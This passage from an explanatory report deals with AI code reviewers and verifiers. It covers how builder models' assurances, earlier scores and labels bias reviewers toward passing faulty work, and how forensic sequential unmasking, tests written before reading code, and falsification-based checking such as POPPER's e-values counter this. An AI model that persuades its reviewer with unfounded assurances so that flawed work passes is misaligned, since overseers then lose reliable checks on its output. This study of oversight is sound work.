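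A builder's account also tends to push the reviewer towards a pass. On four of the five sets of tasks, the reviewers resisted false praise better than false criticism, and false praise reversed between 5% and 34% of correct rejections. The exception was SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software, where false praise reversed 36% of correct rejections and false criticism reversed 21% of correct passes. This set is the closest to ordinary code review, so the resistance to praise on the other four gives little reassurance about ordinary code review. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that assurances that code was safe lowered the detection of known faults, and that removing the descriptions of the changes restored detection in all affected cases.

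### Earlier scores and labels

An earlier score can influence a reviewer even without an explanation. Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one version of the prompt, the models also saw that the text was a revision, which attempt it was, and the previous attempt's score. The researchers drew that score at random from below the pass mark, so it contained no information about the text.

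Across 192,000 calls, seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when they saw the earlier score. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. The average drop was 0.05 points for code review, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other kinds of text, but the experiment included only five pieces of code. The earlier scores were always low, so the experiment doesn't test whether a high one would make a reviewer miss faults.

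It is also unclear how much of the drop is anchoring in the strict sense. If the number itself influences the reviewer, a lower earlier score should cause a larger drop. This happened on a summarising task, where GPT-4.1 gave scores that fell by a further 0.27 points for each point the earlier score was lower. On a creative writing task, the same model's scores fell by 0.64 points on average, almost regardless of the earlier score. The model may have been responding to being told that an earlier attempt had failed.

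The same researchers then tested GPT-4.1 on 441 business messages that people had sorted into three classes. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these mistakes when it didn't see the old label and 11.3% when it did. A second opinion is most useful where the first was wrong, and in this test seeing the first label removed about half of that benefit. On the messages that the older classifier had labelled correctly, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when the researchers showed it a wrong label.

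### Can the reviewer simply ignore it?

Instructions to disregard the account have had mixed results. Kapetanovic and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to ignore earlier scores and attempt numbers. With a similar warning on the business messages, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the model saw a wrong label. When the model scored a summary, the warning didn't help. Seeing an earlier score lowered the score it gave by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. Asking the model to reason step by step increased the drop to 0.63.

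Brown and colleagues had more success with one sentence telling Sonnet 4.6 to reach its own conclusion and not defer to anyone's verdict. With that sentence, false notes reversed 5% of correct verdicts, down from 18%. (The 18% is higher than the 11% in the table.) But true notes also corrected fewer wrong verdicts, 12% instead of 30%. The researchers wrote the sentence knowing what kind of note the reviewer would face, so it would probably work less well against an unexpected kind.

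Leaving out the builder's account avoids the need for a warning, but it doesn't remove every reason for leniency. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version of a system for writing mathematical proofs in which the same model wrote and checked each proof in separate calls. The checker couldn't see the prover's session but still often missed subtle flaws, which the paper attributes to the two calls sharing the same habits of reasoning. The paper is a design report, not a controlled test, and gives no figures for the early version.

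Their later system complicates the explanation. With GPT-5.5 in both roles, the checkers accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and mathematicians agreed with all 17. But this system also split the checking into stages and verified citations separately, so better checking may have made up for the shared model. The sample is also small. If one in ten accepted proofs were flawed, all 17 would still be sound about 17% of the time (0.9^17).

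### What the account can reveal

Showing the reviewer the builder's account can help because the reviewer may need information that only the builder has. Code that looks like a mistake may be deliberate, and an explanation of its purpose could prevent a false alarm. The builder may also state an assumption that the specification doesn't support, or admit that it never tested simultaneous retries. Even the misleading note that "keys are stored per session" could lead a sceptical reviewer to ask what happens after a new login and find the double charge sooner.

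Assurances and admitted doubts differ in how much they should change a reviewer's mind. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the claim is true after reading = odds before reading × P(builder writes this | claim true) / P(builder writes this | claim false)

Suppose 80% of a builder's claims are true, and the builder writes "I checked every case" with 95% of its true claims and 90% of its false ones. That sentence should raise the reviewer's confidence in a claim only from 80% to about 81%. Now suppose the builder admits doubt about 5% of its true claims and 10% of its false ones. An admission should lower the reviewer's confidence from 80% to about 67%. These rates are invented, but they show why a routine assurance deserves almost no weight while an admission can be useful. It is therefore dangerous that reviewers, in Brown and colleagues' results, give confident statements the most weight.

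The same experiment provides some evidence that context can help. True notes corrected 477 of the reviewers' 1,041 wrong verdicts. The panel of models attributed 33% of these corrections to a decisive check that the reviewer had previously skipped, and another 38% to re-examining evidence it already had. In the remaining 29%, the reviewer just adopted the note's verdict, which happened to be right. Brown and colleagues conclude that designers should teach reviewers to test what they read against their own evidence rather than blind them to all context.

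Whether a note does more good than harm depends on how often it is right when it contradicts the reviewer. Let t be that share, h the rate at which false notes reverse correct verdicts, and c the rate at which true notes correct wrong ones. The note helps on balance if t × c is greater than (1 − t) × h, or

t > h / (h + c)

The rates in the table give a threshold of about 25% for Sonnet 4.6, 37% for Opus 4.7 and 41% for GPT-OSS-120B. A builder that always reports success contradicts the reviewer only when the reviewer would reject the work. Assuming Opus 4.7 responded to the builder as it did to the expert, the builder's report would therefore help it only if more than about 37% of those rejections were mistaken.

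That assumption is doubtful. The notes in this experiment also gave only a verdict, with no intentions, assumptions or specific doubts. Their benefits are therefore only indirect evidence for showing a reviewer those parts of an account, which are the most likely to be useful.

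## What should the reviewer see, and in what order?

Like code reviewers, fingerprint examiners need some of the information that could bias them. Forensic scientists have developed procedures that control both whether and when an examiner sees such information. Sion and April apply the same idea to software by having the reviewer write tests before reading the code.

### How case information changes forensic judgements

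After the Madrid train bombings, senior FBI examiners wrongly concluded with "100%" certainty that a fingerprint from the scene belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer from Oregon. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) describes several ways information could have biased the examiners. A computer search had already ranked Mayfield's print as similar. The examiners then studied the two prints side by side, without first describing the print from the scene on its own. The colleagues who verified the match also knew the first examiner's conclusion.

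An official investigation concluded that the side-by-side comparison had probably encouraged circular reasoning. An examiner who has just seen a ridge in the suspect's print can easily think they see it in a smudged print from the scene and count it as a point of agreement.

Dror, Charlton and Peron (2006) used the case in an experiment. They showed five experts prints that the same experts had previously judged to be matches, this time suggesting that the prints came from the Mayfield error. According to *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, only one expert still called the prints a match. Three said they didn't match, and one couldn't decide.

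Five experts is a tiny sample, and examiners sometimes contradict themselves without any prompting. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a study in which experts who saw the same prints twice reached a different conclusion 10% of the time. At that rate, the chance that at least four of five experts would change their minds is

5 × 0.1^4 × 0.9 + 0.1^5 ≈ 0.0005

or about one in 2,000, so the story about Mayfield very probably made a difference. But it was an extreme story. In another experiment, which used more ordinary information such as a confession, six experts changed only 6 of 48 earlier decisions. That is 12.5%, barely more than they might have changed anyway.

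The size of the effect therefore varies a lot, but many experiments have found an effect. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review in which Cooper and Meterko counted 29 studies, across 14 forensic disciplines, where confirmation bias influenced the result. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared an unknown perpetrator's face with three candidates, one of whom had supposedly committed similar crimes. The researchers chose that candidate at random, so the information was worthless. Participants still rated that candidate's face as more similar to the perpetrator's and wrongly identified that candidate more often.

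### Linear sequential unmasking

Krane and colleagues proposed a remedy for DNA analysis in a 2008 letter, *Sequential Unmasking*. The examiner should analyse the trace, meaning the material from the crime scene, before seeing the suspect's sample. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, turned this into a stricter procedure called linear sequential unmasking. Together with the screening that they recommend for irrelevant information, it works as follows:

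1. A case manager removes information that the task doesn't require, such as the suspect's criminal record.
2. The examiner studies the trace alone and records its features.
3. The examiner records how confident this analysis is.
4. The examiner sees the suspect's sample and compares it with the trace.
5. The examiner may revise the analysis of the trace, but only within set limits, and documents every change.

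The limits on revision are the main difference from the 2008 version, which allowed any change the examiner documented. Dror and colleagues object that documentation only makes a biased change easier to spot. But seeing the suspect's sample can also help the examiner notice a real oversight, so a complete ban on changes would leave some mistakes uncorrected.

They suggest several compromises. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add features but not delete any. It could also base the rules on the confidence ratings, letting examiners revise tentative judgements fairly freely but requiring a blind review by a colleague when they change a confident one. If an examiner is unsure about much of the trace, several examiners could analyse it separately and agree on a description before any of them sees the suspect's sample.

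This procedure suits tasks that compare one sample with another. *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) extends it to other expert decisions. LSU-E orders information by how strongly it could bias the expert, how objective it is, and how relevant it is to the task.

Quigley-McBride and colleagues rate common kinds of information on these properties from 1 to 5. The suspect's print and another examiner's verdict both get a 4 for biasing power. But the suspect's print gets a 1 for irrelevance, because no comparison is possible without it, while the other examiner's verdict gets a 5. So the examiner should see the suspect's print late and should not see the other examiner's verdict at all. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, but they show that biasing power alone is not enough reason to withhold information.

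Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, extends the ordering to other people's interpretations. Jurors should listen to a recording before they read its transcript, and a crime scene investigator should form a hypothesis before the police share theirs. A reviewer could likewise record a verdict before reading the builder's explanation.

### Objections to hiding context

*Science, evidence, law, and justice* notes a persistent argument against hiding context, which is that more information leads to more accurate decisions. A confession, for example, does make it more likely that the suspect left the print. Thompson responds with a statistical model in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*. Two prints from the same finger are usually more similar than prints from different fingers, but the ranges overlap, so an examiner has to decide how much similarity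 is enough to declare a match, and incriminating information can lead the examiner to accept less similarity.

To see why this matters, suppose that similarity scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 3 for prints from the same finger and on 0 for prints from different fingers. (These numbers are invented.)

| Threshold for a match | Matches declared, same finger | Matches declared, different fingers | Ratio |
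|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 69% | 0.6% | 111 |
| 2.0 | 84% | 2.3% | 37 |

The lower threshold lets the examiner identify more of the people who left a print, but it nearly quadruples false matches and makes a declared match only a third as strong as evidence.

The court may also count the same evidence twice. If a confession helped to persuade the examiner, the court hears about the confession and then about a match that partly depends on it. Dror describes the same problem with eyewitnesses and DNA examiners. In software, the person who decides on a release can already read the builder's assurance that retries are safe. If the reviewer approved the code only because of that assurance, the approval gives that person no new evidence.

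Another objection is that hiding the wrong information can ruin an investigation. Freeman and Strömmer (2021), in a *Letter to the Editor*, discuss the killing of George Floyd, whom a police officer held face down with a knee on his neck for nine minutes. To avoid bias, the pathologist declined to watch video of this before the autopsy. The autopsy found fentanyl and heart disease but no obvious injury to the airway, so someone who knew only the state of the body could easily have settled on the wrong cause of death. Freeman and Strömmer argue that the circumstances of a death in custody are the starting point for the investigation and that nobody should hide them at any stage.

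They would be more willing to hide the race of the people involved. They suggest identifying details likely to cause bias by imagining the same events with different people. If that would change the verdict, the identities are influencing it when they shouldn't. A developer can actually run this test by giving fresh sessions of a reviewer the same code under different authors' names.

Sequential unmasking also does little about examiners who contradict themselves without any outside influence. The experiments on context measured how much it biases examiners, but not how many errors unmasking would prevent. Quigley-McBride and colleagues observed in 2022 that most discussion of the method had been conceptual and that laboratories had to work out how to implement it themselves.

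### Tests before code

In Sion and April's procedure, the code has the role of the suspect's fingerprint. The reviewer needs to see it eventually, but seeing it too early could affect how the reviewer reads the specification. In their study, the procedure had these steps:

1. The reviewer receives the specification and the name of the component under test. It writes tests from these alone.
2. The software freezes the tests.
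3. The reviewer gets read-only access to the code and adds tests for cases that the code suggests.
4. The software makes small deliberate changes to the program and shows the reviewer up to six altered versions that its tests failed to catch. The reviewer may add tests that catch them.
5. The software runs all the tests and sends the builder a counterexample for each failure, but never the test itself.

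The reviewer can add to its frozen tests but can't change or remove them, which is one of the compromises that Dror and colleagues propose for fingerprints. Misleading code can therefore affect only the tests added later.

The study measured how many faults the resulting tests could find. It used three small services written in Python, for documents and payments, room bookings, and equipment loans. Each had a correct reference version and a specification with ten requirements. Sion and April wrote the documents and payments service, while two AI models that had no other role in the study wrote the other two. The services had 14, 17 and 15 planted faults respectively, 46 in total. Each fault was a small edit to the reference version that a few basic tests missed but a larger hidden set caught.

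For each service, a session of Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote a program and its own tests, with up to five rounds to fix failures. Fresh sessions of the same model then acted as reviewers. A set of tests counted as finding a planted fault only if at least one test passed on the reference version and failed on the faulty copy. Reviewers therefore got no credit for a test that rejects everything. Sion and April repeated the process five times per service.

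| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults found | Genuinely wrong tests | Extra tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 85.1% | 0.6% | none |
| Reviewer with the specification only | 90.6% | 1.9% | 67,400 |
| Reviewer with specification and code together | 93.7% | 1.0% | 76,400 |
| Reviewer with specification first, code later | 95.4% | 0.7% | 125,900 |

(The percentages of faults are averages over the three services. Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes.)

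Before the runs, Sion and April had registered the prediction that the full procedure would find more faults than the builder's tests. They compared the two detection rates for each fault. The reviewer did better on 11 faults and the builder on one, and they tied on 34. If neither had an advantage, each of the 12 untied faults would be like a coin toss, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be

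2 × (1 + 12) / 2^12 ≈ 0.006

So luck is an unlikely explanation for the gain, although the gain was uneven. The detection rate rose from 77.1% to 92.9% for documents and payments and from 84.7% to 100% for room bookings. For equipment loans it stayed at 93.3%, because both sets of tests found the same 14 of 15 faults in every run.

Most of the faults that made the difference involved an interaction that the builder had programmed correctly but never tested. The payment service had two such faults, one that tied idempotency keys to a login session and one that did the same to pagination markers. Over five runs, the builder's tests found them in 0 of 10 cases and the reviewer's in 6 of 10.

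### How much did the order help?

The results are clearer evidence for using a separate reviewer than for showing it the specification first. The reviewer that read the specification and code together did better than the one that never saw the code. Showing the specification first and the code later raised the detection rate by only another 1.7 points and used about 65% more tokens.

The study also couldn't test the main reason for the order, which is to keep the reviewer from adopting a mistake in the code. Every program the builder wrote passed all the hidden tests, so the reviewer had no mistake to adopt. If anything, reading the code would have helped the reviewer reach the correct interpretation.

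Sion and April report that tests from the specification phase caught more faults than tests from the code phase. The full procedure was run five times on 46 faults, which gave 230 chances to catch a fault. Tests from both phases caught the fault in 186 cases, tests from the specification phase alone in 27, and tests from the code phase alone in 7. But this comparison favours the specification phase, because the reviewer already had its earlier tests when it read the code and had little reason to write similar ones.

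The questions that reviewers asked are better evidence for showing the specification first. Sion and April had left five points open in the specification for documents and payments, including whether an empty idempotency key is valid. The reviewer that saw only the specification raised this question in three of five runs, and the reviewer that saw the specification first raised it in all five. Neither the reviewer that read the specification and code together nor the builder ever raised it. A plausible reason is that code always does something with an empty key, so someone reading the code may not notice that the specification doesn't cover this case. However, this evidence comes from only one service and five runs, and a reviewer from another developer didn't raise the question even when it saw the specification first.

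It is also unclear how much of the improvement over the builder came from independence. Unlike the builder, the reviewer spent tens of thousands of extra tokens on testing and, in the code phase, saw altered programs that its tests had missed. The builder might have found the same faults with the same budget and an instruction to write more tests. The altered programs can't explain the whole gain, because the reviewer with only the specification never saw them and still beat the builder, but that reviewer also had a larger budget. A fair comparison would give the builder's session the same number of tokens and the same feedback.

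### Wrong tests and blocked releases

Between 0.7% and 2.3% of the reviewers' tests were wrong. That range includes the tests by a reviewer from another developer, which found fewer faults. The problem first looked more serious because between 7% and 11% of the tests failed on the correct reference version. After the runs, Sion and April discovered that most of these tests were fine. The reviewers had often written one test to run on a list of inputs, but the software that ran the tests called it with no input, so it crashed on every program. This defect accounted for 282 of the 323 tests that had seemed wrong.

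The detection figures excluded every test that failed on the reference, so the defect made the reviewers look slightly worse than they were. When Sion and April ran the affected tests properly, the reviewer was ahead of the builder on 11 faults and behind on none.

The defect had a much greater effect on the release gate, a rule that blocks any program that fails at least one test. With the full procedure, the gate blocked correct programs in 14 of 15 runs. After Sion and April corrected the defect, it still blocked 8 of 15, although only 0.7% of the tests were wrong. A gate like this is very sensitive to rare errors. If 0.7% of tests are wrong and a reviewer writes 100 of them, the chance that at least one is wrong is

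1 − 0.993^100 ≈ 0.50

assuming that the errors are independent. One wrong test can be enough to block a correct program. A reviewer that writes more tests will tend to find more faults and also block more good releases.

The builders were free to reject bad counterexamples, and no program became incorrect because of one. In one run, the builder correctly explained that the tests had failed because they were called without arguments, and it left its code unchanged. If the gate had shown a person that objection alongside the failed tests, the person could have resolved the dispute quickly.

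Since every program was correct, the study could measure how often the gate blocks good programs but not how often it lets faulty ones through, which is the more dangerous error for a shop that takes payments. The planted faults partly make up for this, but they may differ from the mistakes AI builders make. Only 12 faults separated the builder from the reviewer, all three services were small, and there was just one builder model. Sion and April had also revised the documents and payments service after an earlier pilot. Reviewers received the specification directly, so the study didn't test the human-approved contract that the full framework requires.

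### What withholding context costs

A reviewer can only check a program against requirements it knows about. Suppose the packet said that a retry must not charge a customer twice but left out the rule that a key belongs to a user. The reviewer might still produce two transactions by logging out and back in, but it might assume that a new login starts a new purchase and wrongly pass the code.

Missing context can also cause false alarms. Suppose the shop has decided that a retry with a different amount should return the original result. A reviewer that doesn't know this could report a bug when the server ignores the new amount.

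Some of the genuinely wrong tests in Sion and April's study arose in a similar way. In two runs, the gate blocked a correct program because the reviewer's tests required it to accept passwords made of characters that the system couldn't encode. The specification didn't address such passwords, but the reference version happened to accept them, so checking the tests against it didn't expose the error. Tests in established benchmarks can have the same flaw. In a pilot with 20 tasks from two public benchmarks, the only program that failed its hidden tests did so because they required a particular response to a negative number, which the specification didn't mention.

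*GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) shows how to hide tests without hiding requirements. In this benchmark, coding agents add rules to video games. One task requires that a character be able to climb low steps from any direction but not tall ones. The agent sees this rule and can try an example in which the character approaches a step from one side. The scored tests include an approach from the opposite side, with a wall further along that is too tall to climb. The agent doesn't see this layout or the scoring code, but the rule it was given covers both the new direction and the wall.

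Che and colleagues also check the hidden tests before using them. The tests must accept two different correct programs, so that they don't penalise an unexpected but valid design. They must reject a program with common mistakes and versions that each lack one required ability. When the researchers left out the check with incomplete versions, some incorrect submissions passed. This screening takes work, and 72 of roughly 200 task ideas made it into the benchmark. A reviewer that writes new tests for every claim usually can't rely on having a correct program to check them against.

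Confidence ratings like those in forensic science could reduce false alarms with less work. The reviewer could mark each test as based on either an explicit sentence in the specification or the reviewer's own interpretation. A failed test based on interpretation would send a question to a person instead of automatically stopping the release. The password tests would probably have been marked as interpretation. Sion and April didn't try this, and it would work only if the reviewer could tell the two kinds of test apart.

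The reviewer's questions also let the shop supply missing context without passing on the builder's account. If the reviewer asks about empty keys, the person responsible for the specification can decide how to handle them and add the answer. The builder shouldn't decide this alone, because it could choose whatever rule its code already follows.

It is usually better to delay relevant information that could bias the reviewer than to exclude it. Brown and colleagues found that an accurate note from outside sometimes led a reviewer to make a decisive check that it had skipped. The reviewer can still benefit from such a note after it has frozen its first tests and recorded a provisional verdict, and anyone can then see what changed. A developer can also run one fresh AI session with the extra information and another without it, then examine any disagreement. This comparison is harder to arrange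 in a forensic laboratory.

For the payment claim, a reasonable order would be:

| When | What the reviewer sees | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First | The specification, including the rule that a key belongs to a user | Without it, the reviewer can't recognise a violation. |
| First | The exact claim that requests with the same key leave at most one transaction | It settles what would count as a refutation. |
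| First | Instructions for sending payments and looking up transactions | The reviewer needs them to write tests, and they don't reveal how the code stores keys. |
| First | Decisions that a person has approved, such as how to treat a retry with a different amount | They prevent false alarms about intended behaviour. |
| After the reviewer freezes its first tests | The code | It suggests further cases to test, but could also persuade the reviewer that keys belong to login sessions. |
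| After the reviewer freezes its first tests | The builder's tests and logs | They show which cases the builder left out, but reflect the builder's reading of the specification. |
| After the reviewer freezes its first tests | Records of double charges in the shop's previous payment system | They point to failures that happen in practice, but could narrow the reviewer's search if it saw them first. |
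| After the reviewer records a provisional verdict | The builder's assumptions and admitted gaps, such as not having tested simultaneous retries | They may prompt a check that the reviewer skipped. |
| Never | Assurances such as "retries are safe" | They can sway the reviewer and contain almost no evidence. |
| Never | Another reviewer's verdict or an earlier score | The reviewer's verdict is useful as a second opinion only if it doesn't depend on the first. |
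| Never | The builder's name and the release deadline | Neither has any bearing on whether a retry charges the customer twice. |

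## How can a reviewer be made to seek refutation?

A reviewer can receive the right evidence in the right order and still run only tests that the code was always going to pass. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that tests can refute a scientific hypothesis but never prove it. The same applies to the payment claim. A single key with two transactions refutes it, but even after a thousand correct retries, the next one could charge the customer twice.

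People do rely on tested software, though, so passing a test must sometimes be evidence that the software works. According to *The Certainty Bound* (2026), Popper held that a hypothesis deserves provisional acceptance once it survives serious attempts to refute it, but he had no formal way to specify how serious an attempt was. The philosopher Deborah Mayo addressed this with her concept of severity. According to *Confirming the Null* (2024), she says a hypothesis passes a severe test if the result fits the hypothesis and the test would very probably have given a worse fit if the hypothesis were false.

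### Weak and severe tests

For a test that ends in a pass or a failure, two ratios capture most of this idea:

strength of a pass = P(pass | claim true) / P(pass | claim false)

strength of a failure = P(fail | claim false) / P(fail | claim true)

Suppose a weak test of the payment claim retries once, straight after a timeout, in the same login session. A severe set of tests also covers new logins, restarts and simultaneous requests. (These numbers are invented.)

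| Test | Correct code passes | Faulty code passes | Strength of a pass | Strength of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 10 |
| Severe | 95% | 5% | 19 | 19 |

A reviewer that was 80% confident in the claim should be 81% confident after the weak test passes and 99% after the severe tests pass. If the weak test fails, confidence should drop to about 29%. So failing a weak test can be strong evidence against a claim, even though passing it is almost no evidence for the claim.

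*The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) objects that Mayo's account gives no general way to construct the probability of a result if the claim is false. This is a problem for code review because "faulty code" covers many different faults. A reviewer can partly avoid it by naming particular faults. In Sion and April's study, for example, the builder's tests missed the two faults involving login sessions in all ten cases, and the reviewer's tests missed them in four. If correct code always passes, a pass on the builder's tests had a strength of 1 against those faults, which is no evidence that they were absent. A pass on the reviewer's tests had a strength of 1/0.4 = 2.5. Both sets of tests were much more severe against other faults, so a reviewer should state which faults its tests would probably have caught.

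Severity also depends on how the reviewer got the result. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) explains that Mayo requires an audit of the whole testing process, including the unreported parts. If the reviewer reran an unreliable test until it passed, the pass is weak evidence, like the builder's best run out of 20.

### Do models look for counterexamples?

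In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason showed 29 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the rule behind them. They could propose other sets of three numbers and learn whether each one fitted. The rule was any three increasing numbers, and only six people got it right at the first attempt. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and hear that it fits, but it fits both rules, so the result doesn't show which is correct. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have revealed the mistake, because it fits the real rule but not the suspected one.

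*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave similar puzzles to language models in eleven configurations, with up to 45 tests per puzzle. In every configuration, the models proposed more tests that fitted their current guess than tests that contradicted it, at ratios from 1.4:1 to 7:1. Models that tried more contradicting tests tended to find the rule more often.

Two instructions borrowed from research on people together raised the average success rate of models with a reasoning mode from 42% to 56%. One told the model to take a property of its last example and try the opposite. The other told it to find two rules at once, one for the numbers that fit and one for the numbers that don't. Models without a reasoning mode improved from 19% to 25% with the instruction to try opposites, but fell to 13% with the instruction to find two rules. The study used models from 2024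 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so current models may need less prompting.

Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge that a test that fits the current guess can still refute it if the true rule is narrower than the guess. This is the usual situation in a review. The payment claim implies that every retry is safe, so every retry is a test that fits the claim, and any of them could refute it. Telling the reviewer to "try something different" is therefore too vague. The reviewer should choose the retry most likely to go wrong if the code is faulty.

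### Designing the tests

A reviewer can do this in six steps, shown here for the payment claim.

1. **Make the claim precise.** Here that means at most one transaction per user and key.
2. **Derive what the claim forbids.** It forbids two transactions with the same user and key, whatever happened between the requests. It doesn't forbid two users from each paying with the same key, because a key belongs to a user. A reviewer that reported this as a fault would raise a false alarm.
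3. **Rank the tests.** The reviewer lists ways in which the code could break the rule and estimates how differently correct and faulty code would behave in each test.
4. **Fix the failure criteria.** A test fails if the database contains more than one successful charge for the same user and key one minute after the last request. An error page alone is not a failure. If the test payment provider is offline, the test has no result.
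5. **Run the tests.** Each one starts from a clean database, and the reviewer keeps every result, including those of tests that didn't finish.
6. **Report what was not tested.** Here that includes simultaneous retries that reach different servers.

The ranking might look like this, again with invented numbers:

| Test | Correct code passes | Faulty code passes | Strength of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
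| Log out, log back in and retry | 99% | 60% | 1.65 |
| Send two retries at the same moment | 97% | 65% | 1.5 |
| Restart the server before retrying | 98% | 80% | 1.2 |
| Retry at once in the same session | 99% | 90% | 1.1 |

Running all four is better than repeating the best one. The strengths of several passes multiply only if the results are independent both when the code is correct and when it is faulty. Ten immediate retries would have a combined strength of 1.1^10 ≈ 2.6 if they were independent, but code that handles the first retry correctly will almost certainly handle the other nine.

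Fixing the criteria in advance protects against both a reviewer determined to find a fault, who could count an error page as a failure, and a lenient one, who could dismiss a second charge as a database delay. The estimates in the ranking are harder to get right, but a developer can improve them by counting how many planted faults each test catches.

The same approach works for claims about data. To test whether an algorithm predicts what its designers intended, *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) tries to refute the claim that it does. The test is meant to catch, with high probability, any algorithm that violates a property the claim requires.

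### POPPER

A difference in a dataset may be due to chance. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that chooses its own tests while limiting the risk of mistaking a chance difference for a real one.

One of its hypotheses was that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a signalling protein in the immune system. POPPER tries to refute the opposite statement, that ZAP70 does not regulate it. Statisticians call a statement in this role the null hypothesis. Each round has four steps:

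1. A design agent derives a "sub-hypothesis", something measurable that should hold if the null hypothesis is true. For example, if ZAP70 has no effect on interleukin-2, rare variants of the gene should have no association with immune traits that depend on interleukin-2. The agent then criticises and revises its own proposal.
2. A relevance checker, which is another call to a language model, rates how strongly the null hypothesis implies the sub-hypothesis. POPPER discards proposals with low ratings.
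3. An execution agent writes and runs code to test the sub-hypothesis and returns a p-value.
4. The software combines this p-value with the earlier ones. It either declares the original hypothesis validated or starts another round, up to a fixed limit.

This system has an internal information barrier. The design agent sees the names and descriptions of the tables and columns, along with the results of earlier tests, but not the data, so it can't look through the data for a pattern and then propose a test of that pattern.

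### Combining tests with e-values

POPPER combines its results using e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number calculated from data, and its expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true.

An e-value is like the payout from a $1 bet against the null hypothesis, at odds that give no profit on average if the null hypothesis is true. If the payout is $20, either the bet was very lucky or the null hypothesis is false. The chance of reaching $20 by luck is at most 1/20, because a higher chance would push the average payout above $1. In general, rejecting the null hypothesis when the e-value reaches 1/α keeps the chance of a false rejection at or below α.

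To turn a p-value into an e-value, POPPER uses a formula called a calibrator. One version is

e = 0.5 / √p

If the null hypothesis is true and p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average of this e is

∫₀¹ 0.5/√p dp = 1

as the definition requires. Suppose three tests give p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.04, and the permitted error rate is 5%, so the threshold is 1/0.05 = 20.

| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
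|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 31.25 |

The product passes 20 after the third test, so the system rejects the null hypothesis. If the third p-value had been 1, its e-value would have been 0.5 and the product would have fallen to 6.25. Useless tests tend to lower the product, so a system is unlikely to reach the threshold just by running more of them.

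E-values let the system decide after each test whether to continue. If the null hypothesis is true, the next e-value has an expected value of at most 1 whatever the earlier results, so no stopping rule based on those results can raise the expected product above 1. With ordinary p-values, a system that runs up to three independent tests and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 has a 14% chance of a false rejection. The drawback of e-values is that each test counts for less. With this calibrator, a single test would need a p-value of 0.000625 or lower to reach the threshold of 20.

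For ZAP70, the permitted error rate was 10%, so the threshold was 10. The first test gave a p-value of 1.0 and the second 0.0088, which brought the product to 2.67. The third test didn't finish. The fourth gave 0.00047, and POPPER declared the hypothesis validated with a product of 30.78. (The three finished tests alone would give about 61. The reported figure is half that, as if the unfinished test had counted as a p-value of 1.)

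### What the guarantee assumes

The error limit is a theorem, but it depends on three assumptions about the tests.

- **Relevance.** If the null hypothesis is true, every sub-hypothesis must be true as well.
- **Valid p-values.** Each p-value must be valid given the data that POPPER has already used, and the choice of test must not depend on data it hasn't used yet. The models' training must also be independent of the data.
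- **Honest stopping.** The decision to stop must depend only on the evidence so far.

Relevance is the easiest assumption to violate. One of the ZAP70 tests checked whether the gene's activity correlates across tissues with that of genes related to interleukin-2. Two genes can be active in the same tissues without one regulating the other, so the sub-hypothesis of no correlation could be false even if the main null hypothesis were true. The assumption about training is also doubtful for well-known public datasets, because a model's training data may include papers that report what those datasets contain.

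Huang and colleagues measured the error rate by shuffling columns of data so that the null hypothesis was true. Their target error rate was 10%. They used two collections of hypotheses, one from published research in several fields (DiscoveryBench) and one about genes that regulate immune proteins. The table shows how many false and true hypotheses each method validated, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model for POPPER.

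| Method | DiscoveryBench, false | DiscoveryBench, true | Interleukin-2, false | Interleukin-2, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 63.8% | 8.2% | 58.0% |
| POPPER without the relevance checker | 13.4% | 61.0% | 34.0% | 89.7% |
| POPPER with Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31.1% | 74.1% | 26.4% | 80.0% |
| A general coding agent (ReAct) | 7.8% | 38.3% | 0% | 1.0% |

(Fisher's method combines p-values on the assumption that they are independent.)

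POPPER was close to the target in both cases, although 10.3% is slightly above the target, not below it as the paper states. The variation between runs was large enough to explain the difference. Removing the relevance checker quadrupled the error rate for the interleukin-2 hypotheses. But the checker was not perfect. In a sample of 90 proposals, it rated 85% as strongly implied, while human raters gave that rating to 77%.

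The theorem also didn't protect against a weak model. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER validated 23% of the false hypotheses on DiscoveryBench and 78% of those about interleukin-2. Among 128 failed runs, the most common problem was a misinterpreted p-value (36%). In another 17%, the agent chose a test that the main hypothesis didn't logically support.

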